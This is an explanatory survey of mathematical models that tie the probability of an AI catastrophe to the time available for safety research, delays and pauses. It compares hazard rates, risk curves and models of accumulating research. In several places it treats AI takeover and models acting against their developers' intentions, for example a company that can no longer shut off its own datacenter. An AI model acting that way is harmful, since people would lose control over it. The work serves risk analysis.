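# Formal models of AI catastrophe risk as a function of preparation time

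## What the models calculate: arrival dates, hazards and probabilities

Formal models of AI catastrophe risk treat the probability of a disaster from artificial intelligence as a function of how long people have to prepare before dangerous systems exist. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built more than a dozen such models since 2013, most of them since 2024. The models express mathematically what many people already claim, that powerful AI will be more dangerous the sooner it arrives, because safety research, institutions and agreements between rivals all take time.

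The claim is older than the present debate. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about fast progress in computer hardware in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gave the usual reason, which is that delay leaves humanity more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. By 2026 the claim had become a political demand. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) until 2040. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, advocated slowing AI development so that safety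 research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter with a similar aim.

The claim that more preparation time lowers the risk of catastrophe, when stated only in words, leaves out most of what a decision depends on. To write it as an equation, an author has to specify a risk curve, the function that gives the probability of catastrophe for each possible arrival date. A curve that falls by one percentage point a year has very different consequences from one that halves every year. The author also has to choose a unit, since risk per month and total risk are different quantities, and include a term for what people do with the time, since time alone doesn't reduce risk. Specifying all this doesn't make the inputs true. Gan (2026), for example, writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard,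 and the Speed of Frontier AI* that his figures "describe a scenario; they are not estimates".

### What arrives, and what counts as a catastrophe

The arrival date is when AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe first exists. Preparation time is the time between now and that date, or the extra time that a delay or pause adds. Authors use different milestones for arrival. McAleese uses the creation of the first superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) first becomes technically deployable, and treats its launch as a separate, possibly later event. Gan starts counting when AI can automate software engineering and dates arrival to when it surpasses top human experts in every field.

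The meaning of "catastrophe" varies more, and the differences have larger consequences. In Bostrom's basic model it means the immediate death of everyone. McAleese uses the broader idea of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is about irreversible AI takeover, and acknowledges that it is hard to say when a takeover has happened. It suggests that an early marker might be a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own datacenter, and a late one the death of more than a billion people. Fudenberg and Koh define disaster as anything that permanently ends the profits of both firms in their game, and do not count losses to the rest of society.

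A 75 percent chance of takeover and a 10 percent chance of extinction may therefore be compatible. Authors also add up risk over different periods. Gan includes only the risk while AI is advancing from his first milestone to his second. He assumes that the danger ends at the second, for instance because a very capable AI still under human control helps to align its successors. McAleese includes every existential risk, from AI or anything else, for as long as it lasts.

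### From hazard rates to probabilities

Many of the models represent danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

The formula comes from multiplying survival chances. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month is about 99 percent, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent. Gan (2026) applies the formula to the same case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Twelve months at 0.01 a month give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

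Reading a cumulative hazard of 0.12 as a 12 percent probability causes little error, but the error grows as the hazard rises. Ten years at a hazard rate of 1 percent a month give a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which cannot be a probability; the probability is about 70 percent. One month at a hazard rate of 1.2 per month gives the same probability, and the full-speed path in Gan's scenario ends at that rate.

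A probability P can be converted back to a cumulative hazard with H = −ln(1 − P). In the AI Futures Project's worked example, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. A regulator's cap on risk lowers the probability to 40 percent and the cumulative hazard to about 0.51, reductions of 35 percentage points and 63 percent respectively. Gan also considers a less dangerous world, where full speed carries a 25 percent risk and the same regime lowers it to 10 percent. The probability falls by 15 percentage points, and the cumulative hazard again falls by about 63 percent. Measured in percentage points, the policy looks more than twice as good in the first world, although it removes about the same share of the cumulative hazard in both.

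Gan uses "the value of a month" for the fall in cumulative hazard, H, from one more month of delay. This can also be misread as a fall in probability. A value of 1 percent means that H drops by 0.01, while the probability of catastrophe, P, drops by about 0.01 × (1 − P). That is 0.25 percentage points when P is 75 percent and 0.9 points when P is 10 percent.

Modellers accept this awkward unit because hazards can be added across sources and months, while probabilities cannot. The AI Futures Project assumes three leading companies and says that a total risk of 40 percent allows each of them roughly 1 percent a month. That is right if the period is 18 months, since a 40 percent risk equals a total hazard of 0.51, which divided by three companies and 18 months is 0.95 percent. If slower development extended the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only 0.57 percent a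 month.

### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The operation carries a step risk (also called a transition risk), which is incurred all at once by making an advance, whatever the speed. Living with the untreated disease carries a small danger every day. This is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as one stays in a dangerous condition. Postponing the operation by a month adds a month of disease and leaves the operation as dangerous as before, unless the surgeon improves in the meantime.

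Writers apply the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI in two easily confused ways. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as the step and the world without it, exposed to asteroids and nuclear war, as the state. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) sets up the problem the same way. State risk here is background risk, unrelated to the awaited AI. Gan attributes both risks to AI itself. Having a model of a given capability in use is a state, because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step.

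Gan writes the accounting as a sum over capability levels F, which run from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the last. With no safety research at all,

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at level F, t′(F) is the time developers spend per unit of capability at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The speed of development affects only the first integral, which increases when development is slower.

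In an invented example, state hazard is 1 percent a month throughout, and the whole climb carries a step risk of 0.2 in cumulative hazard. If the climb takes 18 months, state risk is 0.18, the total is 0.38 and the probability of catastrophe is 32 percent. If it takes developers 36 months, state risk doubles to 0.36, step risk stays the same and the probability rises to 43 percent. Under these assumptions, the popular claim is false and the value of a month is negative.

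Slowing down reduces the risk only if safety research lowers the hazards fast enough to outweigh the longer exposure. If the numbers stay the same, capability rises at an even pace, and research shrinks both hazards by 10 percent a month, compounded continuously, the probability of catastrophe is 16 percent on the 18-month path and 14 percent on the 36-month path. At 5 percent a month, the probabilities are 22 and 23 percent, so the extra 18 months of work don't reduce the risk.

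The rule that speed doesn't change step risk also has an exception. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies technological development in general and finds that faster development can lower total risk where some risky technology already exists. One reason, given in the 2024 version and expressed by the first integral above, is that acceleration shortens the time the world spends at each level of technology. But a passage from their work reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds a condition. Bringing experiments forward doesn't by itself change their cumulative risk, but faster growth does raise transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Ten experiments in a week would then be more dangerous than ten in a year. Gan's equation leaves out this disproportionate increase, which a model should include if haste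 itself causes accidents.

### Two clocks

"More time" can mean more years before powerful AI arrives, or more months in the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly every field. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's staff gave median forecasts for the first milestone, which they call the Automated Coder, ranging from 2027 to 2030. Their worked example has a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half. In November the project published an update whose title places the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. A change like that moves the start of the takeoff period but doesn't necessarily change its length.

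Estimates of how much a year of preparation lowers risk can seem to disagree widely when they refer to different periods. McAleese guesses that one more year of alignment research before superintelligence would lower the risk by about one percentage point, though he calls this estimate very uncertain. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower it from 75 percent to 40 percent, which he chose to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment. Researchers in McAleese's year don't yet have the AI systems that will matter most, whereas Gan's pause happens when AI can already automate software engineering.

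Bostrom writes the launch date as T = T_agi + T_pause, where T_agi is the time until AGI becomes available and T_pause is a deliberate wait after that. He thinks a small change in T_pause plausibly matters more than an equally small change in T_agi, because researchers can study the real system during the pause.

However, the time until AI arrives and the length of the takeoff are linked. Bostrom argued earlier that more hardware would bring AI sooner and also make the takeoff faster. The AI Futures Project warns that intervening early mostly delays the Automated Coder and lengthens takeoff less. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which capability levels are dangerous.

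### Who sets the arrival date

McAleese complained in 2022 that most research had tried to predict the arrival date "as if it were a fixed and inevitable moment". Modellers who take the date as given can use the risk curve to compare the risk of arrival in 2030 with that of arrival in 2040. Binder instead lets a single decision-maker choose when to deploy. Bostrom combines the approaches in his main multiphase model, where the years before AGI are given and the pause is a choice.

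When a model includes rival developers, the arrival date is no longer an input but a result of all their choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm sets its own speed at every moment, anywhere from a full stop to full speed. In Gan's calibration, three competing laboratories complete the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months.

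*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings expected arrival forward, but raises the risk of doom on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. An early arrival may thus go with more danger or less, depending on what made it early. The oldest model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has no dates. Each team chooses its level of safety precautions once, and a team that takes fewer precautions gains an edge in the race.

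In a related model by Jones (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Gan points to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025), who study adoption while society learns about harms, and to Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who study speed limits that adapt to what a regulator learns. Fudenberg and Koh cite Stafford and colleagues (2022) for a model of a race in which waiting allows more learning. Gan's takeoff model also appears in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on verified restraint between countries.

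| Authors | Year | Clock and arrival date | What time buys | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 2013 | No calendar | Nothing directly; teams trade safety for speed | Yes |
| Binder | 2021 | Years; one actor chooses the launch | A safer launch | No |
| McAleese | 2022 | Years; compares early and late arrival | Alignment research | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | 2022 | Race; competitors choose when to act | Learning about the technology | Yes |
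| Jones | 2024 | Years of running AI; a planner chooses | Economic growth, at a constant yearly risk | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman; Gans | 2024; 2025 | Pace of adoption | Knowledge of harms | No |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 2025 | Long-run growth of technology | Delay adds exposure; growth brings safer technology and money for safety | No |
| Bostrom | 2026 | Years until AGI, mostly given; then a chosen pause | Safety progress, fastest just after AGI exists | No |
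| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | 2026 | Time to AGI; follows from firms' spending | Nothing directly; firms split resources between speed and safety | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | 2026 | Continuous; firms choose their speed | A safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate | Two firms |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | 2026 | Pace of development; a regulator limits it | Knowledge of dangers | No |
| Gan, *Risk Ceilings* | 2026 | Takeoff period; a regulator sets the rule | Safety knowledge | A fixed deadline stands in for one |
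| Gan, *Prizes* | 2026 | Takeoff period; laboratories choose their research effort | Safety knowledge | Three laboratories |
| Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* | 2026 | Takeoff period; countries agree on restraint | Safety knowledge | Countries |

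## Choosing the curve that links the arrival date to risk

The simplest models make the probability of catastrophe depend only on when powerful AI arrives. An author picks p0, the probability if it arrived today, and a rule that gives the probability p if it arrives t years from now. These models have no variables for researchers, budgets or rivals, so the rule has to account for everything people do with the extra years. Five rules cover most of what authors assume, explicitly or implicitly.

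| Curve | Risk if AI arrives in t years | Yearly rate at which risk falls | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | p = p0 − s·t, down to zero | s | Every year removes the same amount of risk |
| Exponential decline | p = p0·e^(−rt) | r·p | Every year removes the same share of the remaining risk |
| Exponential decline to a floor f | p = f + (p0 − f)·e^(−rt) | r·(p − f) | Time removes part of the risk and never the rest |
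| S-curve | p/(1 − p) = [p0/(1 − p0)]·e^(−kt) | k·p·(1 − p) | Every year divides the odds of catastrophe by the same factor |
| Threshold at date t* | p = 1 before t*, 0 afterwards | 0, except at t* | Preparation achieves nothing until it is complete |

A decision about delay depends mostly on the third column, because that is the benefit to set against the cost of waiting.

### McAleese's straight line

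McAleese worked out the linear case with numbers. He first estimated the probability that a superintelligence created that same year, 2022, would cause an existential catastrophe. He thought it might be 90 percent or higher with no alignment work at all, because desirable goals are a tiny part of all the goals an AI could have. His lower bound came from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 10 percent, assuming humanity makes a serious effort to prevent one. Because researchers had done some alignment work by 2022, but not much, McAleese settled on 50 percent, which he called very uncertain.

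For the slope, he used his guess of about one percentage point a year. He equates this with an estimate that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve, where "solved" means that the risk is near zero, at something like 1 in 1,000. The two estimates don't support each other, since the second is just 50 percentage points divided by the first.

McAleese considers three influences on the shape of the curve. Diminishing returns would make the risk fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because researchers would solve the easy problems first. Growth in the number of researchers would have the opposite effect, at least until coordination problems set in. Alignment work should also become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will be more certain which techniques its developers will use and will have better models to experiment on. He guesses that together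 the three make the curve roughly linear.

McAleese adds that the average rate of progress would be linear even if progress itself were not. This is a weak defence, because any fall from 50 percent to zero over 50 years averages one percentage point a year, even if it all happens in the final year. Someone deciding whether to wait one more year needs to know how much the risk would fall in that year. McAleese also drops the assumption of linear progress in his conclusion, where he expects diminishing returns to eventually make further delay unattractive.

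McAleese drew the line to compare AI with other existential risks, for which he used Ord's estimates. Per century, these are 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. They total about 0.003 percent a year, so a year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. If these state risks were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, humanity could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. On his own line, though, the benefit runs out after 50 years, and the remaining 950 would add about 3 percentage points of risk without reducing AI risk any further.

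Other new technologies give a stronger reason to hurry. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. McAleese combines these into about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from such technologies, so he accepts that hurrying could lower total risk if these dangers exceed AI risk or are growing. But both percentages are totals for a century. Spread evenly, 8 percent is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of the risk reduction he expects from a year of alignment research.

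He argues that his guesses only need to be right to within a factor of ten. That is true for the state risks, because even at a tenth of his rate, a year of research would outweigh them by a factor of about 30. But it isn't true for the new technologies, because a tenth of his rate is 0.1 points a year, which makes the comparison nearly even.

McAleese also lists ways delay could make AI itself more dangerous. War or worse relations between the great powers could make cooperation harder. Cheaper hardware could allow many small teams to build a superintelligence, including teams that can't afford safety staff. The straight line leaves out these effects, and a curve that included them could slope upwards in places.

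All his inputs are from 2022 and are now outdated. His example of a recent AI system is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and most of the forecasts he collected gave a 50 percent chance of human-level or transformative AI by about 2040. Taken literally, his line gives a 42 percent risk for arrival in 2030 and 32 percent for arrival in 2040.

### Curves that flatten

Exponential decline suits the view that each year of research solves a fixed fraction of the problems still open. Binder and Bostrom both use it for the risk of a launch. If the risk falls by 2 percent of its current value each year, it halves about every 34 years. The risk never reaches zero, and each year of waiting reduces it by a little less than the year before.

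Gan applies the exponential to a different quantity, the hazard rate. If safety research stays equally productive and receives a constant share of effort, safety knowledge in his takeoff model grows in proportion to time, and the hazard rate is multiplied by e^(−σt), where σ is the productivity of the research. Because a slower takeoff also means longer exposure, a later arrival isn't necessarily safer. If all the danger comes from having models in use, and would be a constant h per month without safety research, extending a takeoff of length T by one month adds h·e^(−σT) to the cumulative hazard. The extra month then has negative value, however productive the research is. Anyone who assumes exponential decline therefore has to specify whether it applies to the danger of a single launch or the danger per month.

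The version with a floor comes from economics. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes the probability of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the risk with no effort to reduce it, N people each spend x on reducing it, and α measures how effective the spending is. φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. However much people spend, the risk stays above (1 − φ)·δ0.

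In Jones's baseline, δ0 is 1 percent, φ is one half, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable risk. That would lower the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. His optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. By his formula, this removes two thirds of the removable risk but only one third of the total, leaving about 0.67 percent.

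Replacing money with years gives the floor curve in the table. It suits anyone who believes that preparation cannot remove some of the danger, for example because that danger depends on properties nobody can observe until the real system is running. Nobody knows how high the floor is. Jones tries values of φ from 0, where spending cannot reduce the risk, to 1, where it could eliminate the risk.

### S-curves and thresholds

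In the other two shapes, early preparation has little visible effect. An S-curve appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about a company that builds trading drones and neglects their security. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the company's chance of building a secure system from 0 to 10 percent. A security expert replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, on which improvements multiply the odds rather than add percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves the odds fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0 percent. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent.

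The dialogue is about effort and competence, so turning it into a risk curve requires assuming that time improves the odds at a steady rate. Suppose the risk starts at 99 percent and the odds of catastrophe halve every five years. The risk then falls from 99 to 96 percent in the first decade, and from 61 to 28 percent between years 30 and 40.

With a curve of this shape, judging a delay one year at a time is misleading. If the risk starts at 99.9 percent and the odds improve at the same rate, the first year of delay lowers the risk by only about 0.015 percentage points, less than the 0.08 points of risk a year that Ord's figures imply for other new technologies. Someone who compared those two numbers each year would never choose to wait, although a delay of several decades would remove most of the danger.

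S-curves also appear in models that don't assume them. If the cumulative hazard declines exponentially from a high enough starting level, the probability of catastrophe follows an S-curve. For example, if a cumulative hazard of 5 halves repeatedly, the probability falls from 99.3 percent to 91.8, 71.3, 46.5 and 26.8 percent. The first halving lowers it by 7.5 percentage points and the third by about 25.

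In the extreme case, a threshold, every attempt before some date fails and every attempt after it succeeds, so a delay reduces risk only if it reaches that date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would almost certainly lead to doom, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration to prevent it. But as Bostrom points out, they seem to favour building it eventually, presumably after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. If success depends on such people, five more years of ordinary research would change very little.

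Few authors would claim to know the date of a threshold. Spreading the threshold over many possible dates replaces the sudden change in risk with a gradual one. Models of accumulating research do this by using a probability distribution over the problem's difficulty.

### The same first decade, different later ones

Suppose four modellers agree that the risk is 50 percent today and that the first year of preparation will lower it to 49 percent. They disagree only about the shape of the curve, and one of them believes the risk has a floor of 20 percent. The table shows the risk each modeller expects after 10 and 40 years of preparation, and how much an additional year would then lower it.

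| Curve | Risk after 10 years | Risk after 40 years | Fall in the 11th year | Fall in the 41st year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 points | 1.00 points |
| S-curve | 40.1% | 16.8% | 0.96 points | 0.55 points |
| Exponential | 40.9% | 22.3% | 0.82 points | 0.45 points |
| Exponential with a 20% floor | 41.4% | 27.7% | 0.71 points | 0.26 points |

After ten years the highest and lowest figures are only 1.4 percentage points apart, a difference far too small for any method of estimating the risk to detect. In the surveys that McAleese cites, one group of experts put the chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average, while the median expert in another group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent. The four modellers could agree perfectly for a decade about how fast the risk was falling and still be unable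 to settle which curve is right, even though their forecasts for the fortieth year range from 10 to nearly 28 percent.

The choice of curve hardly matters for short horizons. If AI is due in five years, the risk is between 45 and 45.4 percent on all four curves, and losing one of those years would raise it by 0.87 to 1 percentage point, depending on the curve. Someone who expects powerful AI before the early 2030s can use a straight line and focus on estimating its slope.

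The shape of the curve matters a great deal over long horizons. A year added after four decades lowers risk nearly four times as much on the line as on the floor curve. After 50 years the line reaches zero and more time no longer lowers risk, while the exponential still gives a risk of 18 percent, which further delay would reduce. Of the four curves, the line therefore favours delay the most in the early decades and the least later on.

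A ten-year postponement falls between these cases. Counting from 2022, as McAleese does, moving arrival from 2030 to 2040 lowers the risk by 10 points on the line, 7.8 on the exponential and 6.6 on the floor curve. All three reductions are large, and the choice of curve changes their size by up to a third. A wrong guess about the first year's progress would matter more, since on the line a slope of 0.1 points per year instead of 1 would cut the reduction from 10 points to 1.

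The S-curve looks harmless in this comparison because it starts at 50 percent risk, where it is steepest. If it started at 99 percent, risk would barely fall for a decade or more, and someone who drew a straight line through those years would conclude that preparation doesn't work.

### Research aimed at the wrong kind of system

In all these curves, risk depends only on the number of years. But a later arrival date may not lower the risk if researchers spend the extra years studying a kind of AI that turns out not to be the dangerous one.

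Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, raised an early version of this objection, which he called nearsightedness. He wrote that someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

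A modeller can express this as a flat early stretch in the curve. Let w be the number of years before researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe, and let a be the fraction of their earlier work that still applies to it. For an arrival later than w, the exponential becomes

p = p0·e^(−r·(a·w + t − w)).

If a is zero, the risk doesn't fall for the first w years. If a is one, the formula is the ordinary exponential.

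For example, suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value for each year of relevant work. AI arrives in 20 years, and researchers identify the right kind of system after 15. If work before that discovery counts for a tenth as much as later work, which is Ord's figure, the 20 years count as only 6.5, and the risk at arrival is 43.8 percent. It would be 33.4 percent if all years counted equally. Delaying arrival by five years lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points if the discovery also comes five years later, but by 4.2 points if the discovery comes on time and developers take five years longer to build the system. The second delay reduces risk about ten times as much, even though AI arrives on the same date in both cases.

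How flat the early stretch is depends on how much future AI will resemble today's. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their abilities by imitating human text and pick up a good deal of ordinary human decency in the process. He expects a later type of AI that works more like a brain and gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, which trains it to pursue whatever a reward signal favours. Such an AI would observe human kindness without any inclination to copy it, so training methods that select the decent behaviour already present in a language model would have nothing to select. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes further, arguing that if language models lack the dangerous traits that theorists predicted, this doesn't refute the theory but suggests that such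 models will never become AGI.

The opposite case is that AGI will share some of its methods with today's systems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is a neural network, and will probably use deep learning too. The essay adds that sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models and the transformer design behind them, and that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning. If so, some of today's research would carry over. Tests of how a system behaves can run on almost any design, whereas monitoring a model's written reasoning requires a model that writes its reasoning down. Safe language models could also help people build and supervise whatever comes next. This makes it hard to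 believe that a is zero, though it doesn't show that a is close to one. Byrnes himself works on how to write reward functions for brain-like AI, so even on his view some of today's research addresses the right kind of system.

Bostrom builds a milder version of the objection into his multiphase model. Safety progress is moderate while researchers have only precursors of AGI to study. It becomes very rapid for a few weeks or months once they have the real system, stays fast for about another year, and then becomes very slow. In an invented example, a risk of 50 percent falls by 2 percent of its value each year and reaches 40.9 percent after ten years. Four months at a yearly rate of 70 percent then bring it down to 27.3 percent, a larger fall than in the whole decade before.

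Early work can still be worthwhile even if progress is faster later. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan asks when during the takeoff a regulator should schedule a 12-month pause devoted to safety research. Even if research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, the best starting date doesn't change, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger in all the months that follow. Waiting is better only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also becomes obsolete before it matters, as can happen with results about a type of AI that developers later abandon.

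The objection also weakens as the expected arrival date gets closer. McAleese noted that research on current methods is more likely to be relevant if powerful AI comes soon, since developers will have had less time to replace those methods. Extra years may therefore be worth much less if they come from AGI requiring an undiscovered method than if they come from people holding back a design they already have. A curve that depends only on the arrival date does not distinguish between these two kinds of delay.

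Work can be useful even during a flat stretch of the curve. Ord thought that early effort spent on recruiting and training people or choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much as later effort, because it increases what everyone can do afterwards. He also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least sure of this effect, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

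## Modelling how safety research accumulates

If a risk curve depends only on when powerful AI arrives, the modelled risk is the same whether 50 or 5,000 people work on safety in the meantime. To distinguish these cases, modellers replace the number of years with a stock of research, which grows as people work and shrinks as old results lose relevance. The risk then depends on the size of the stock when powerful AI arrives.

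Linking the stock of safety research to the risk is harder because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much this research lowers the hazard rate. Several modellers therefore start from uncertainty about how much research the problem needs.

### Logarithmic returns from unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that any smaller amount leaves it entirely unsolved. If D were known, the chance of success would jump from zero to one when the resources spent reached D. For many research problems, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten, and averaging over its possible values makes the chance of success rise gradually. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no range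 from X to 10X should contain more than 30 percent of the probability.

The simplest distribution of this kind is log-uniform, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. D is then as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale the distribution is a flat box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. The chance that z units of work are enough is the share of the box to the left of z:

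P(solved with z units) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the difficulty is between 1 and 1,000 units, which puts a third of the probability in each factor of ten. This is slightly more confident than Cotton-Barratt's test allows. Doubling the stock of work then raises the chance of success by ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, wherever the doubling starts. At one unit of work a year, the chance is 23 percent after five years, 33 percent after ten, 43 percent after 20 and 53 percent after 40, so years 5 to 10 add as much as years 10 to 20.

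If the stock instead grows by 20 percent a year, each year adds ln 1.2 / ln 1,000, or about 2.6 percentage points, until the chance reaches 100 percent. McAleese guessed that diminishing returns and a growing field would combine to produce a straight line, and here that line follows from the assumptions. His slope of one percentage point a year would require the stock to grow by about 7 percent a year.

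The line stays straight only while the field keeps growing. If annual work instead stays at the level of the last year of growth, which is a sixth of the accumulated stock, the stock takes six years to double and another twelve to double again. Twelve extra years of preparation would then add 16 points, compared with 32 under continued growth.

Other beliefs about difficulty give other curves. A Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt discusses as a model of extreme ignorance, has no upper limit. A team that has already spent z units without success has a chance of α/z of succeeding with the next one, where α measures how quickly very hard cases become unlikely. If α is 0.15, each doubling of the stock removes about 10 percent of the remaining chance of failure. When the stock grows at a constant percentage rate, each of the common risk curves corresponds to a belief about difficulty:

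| Belief about the difficulty | Resulting risk curve |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform between two limits | Straight line |
| Pareto | Exponential decline |
| Pareto, with some chance that the problem has no solution | Exponential decline to a floor |
| Log-logistic, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale | S-curve |
| Known exactly | Threshold |

The table assumes that an unsolved problem always leads to catastrophe. If it does so only half the time, the risks are halved. If effort stays constant, all the curves stretch out, because each doubling of accumulated research takes twice as long as the one before. People who disagree about the curve may therefore be disagreeing about how hard the problem is or whether the field will keep growing.

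Researchers also learn from failure, because if they would recognise a solution and haven't found one after z units of work, they can rule out every difficulty below z. In the example, the chance that the next doubling of work succeeds rises from 10 to 15 percent after ten units without success, and to 30 percent after 100. It rises because the example limits difficulty to 1,000 units, so after 500 units of failure, success would be certain within the next 500. Few people believe in such a limit for AI safety, and the Pareto distribution has no such limit.

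Logarithmic returns also fail when people know part of the answer. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a task includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work, so doubling the effort from 10 to 20 units achieves nothing by itself. Conversely, if a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that point. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* adds that progress can be worse than logarithmic, approaching a fixed limit, when the available lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude.

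AI safety may not be a single problem either. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of many problems. If their difficulties are spread out in the same way and each problem gets similar effort, the share solved also rises with the logarithm of the work. The risk could then fall a little with each solution, whereas with a single problem it would stay the same until someone solved it.

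### Cook and Corlouer's model of money, research and influence

In the logarithmic model, somebody has to supply the work. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, let a single funder decide each year how much money to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers and how much to save. Influence can mean personal connections or passing a policy. The three stocks change as follows:

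M′ = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^η_R · R^α_R − δ_R·R

I′ = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) − δ_I·I

M is capital, which grows at the rate r(t) and shrinks as the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence. R and I are the stocks of research and influence. The exponents η set how quickly the returns to a year's spending diminish, and the exponents α determine whether an existing stock makes further gains easier or harder. The δ terms are the shares of these stocks that lose relevance each year. c(t) describes competition. As more groups try to influence AI developers, each dollar buys less, down to a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.

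| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in yearly output from doubling the spending | 23% (η = 0.3) | 15% (η = 0.2) |
| Effect of the existing stock | None (α = 0) | Makes gains cheaper (α = 0.3) |
| Yearly loss of relevance | 3% | 25% |
| Time until half is lost | 23 years | 2.8 years |

Yearly losses limit how much research and influence can accumulate. If research grows by a constant amount each year and loses 3 percent of its stock, it levels off at about 33 years' worth of output. If influence loses 25 percent a year, it levels off at four years' worth, setting other effects aside. On these figures, a long delay would let research build up, but influence would depend mostly on what people had done in the last few years.

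Research and influence together make up preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

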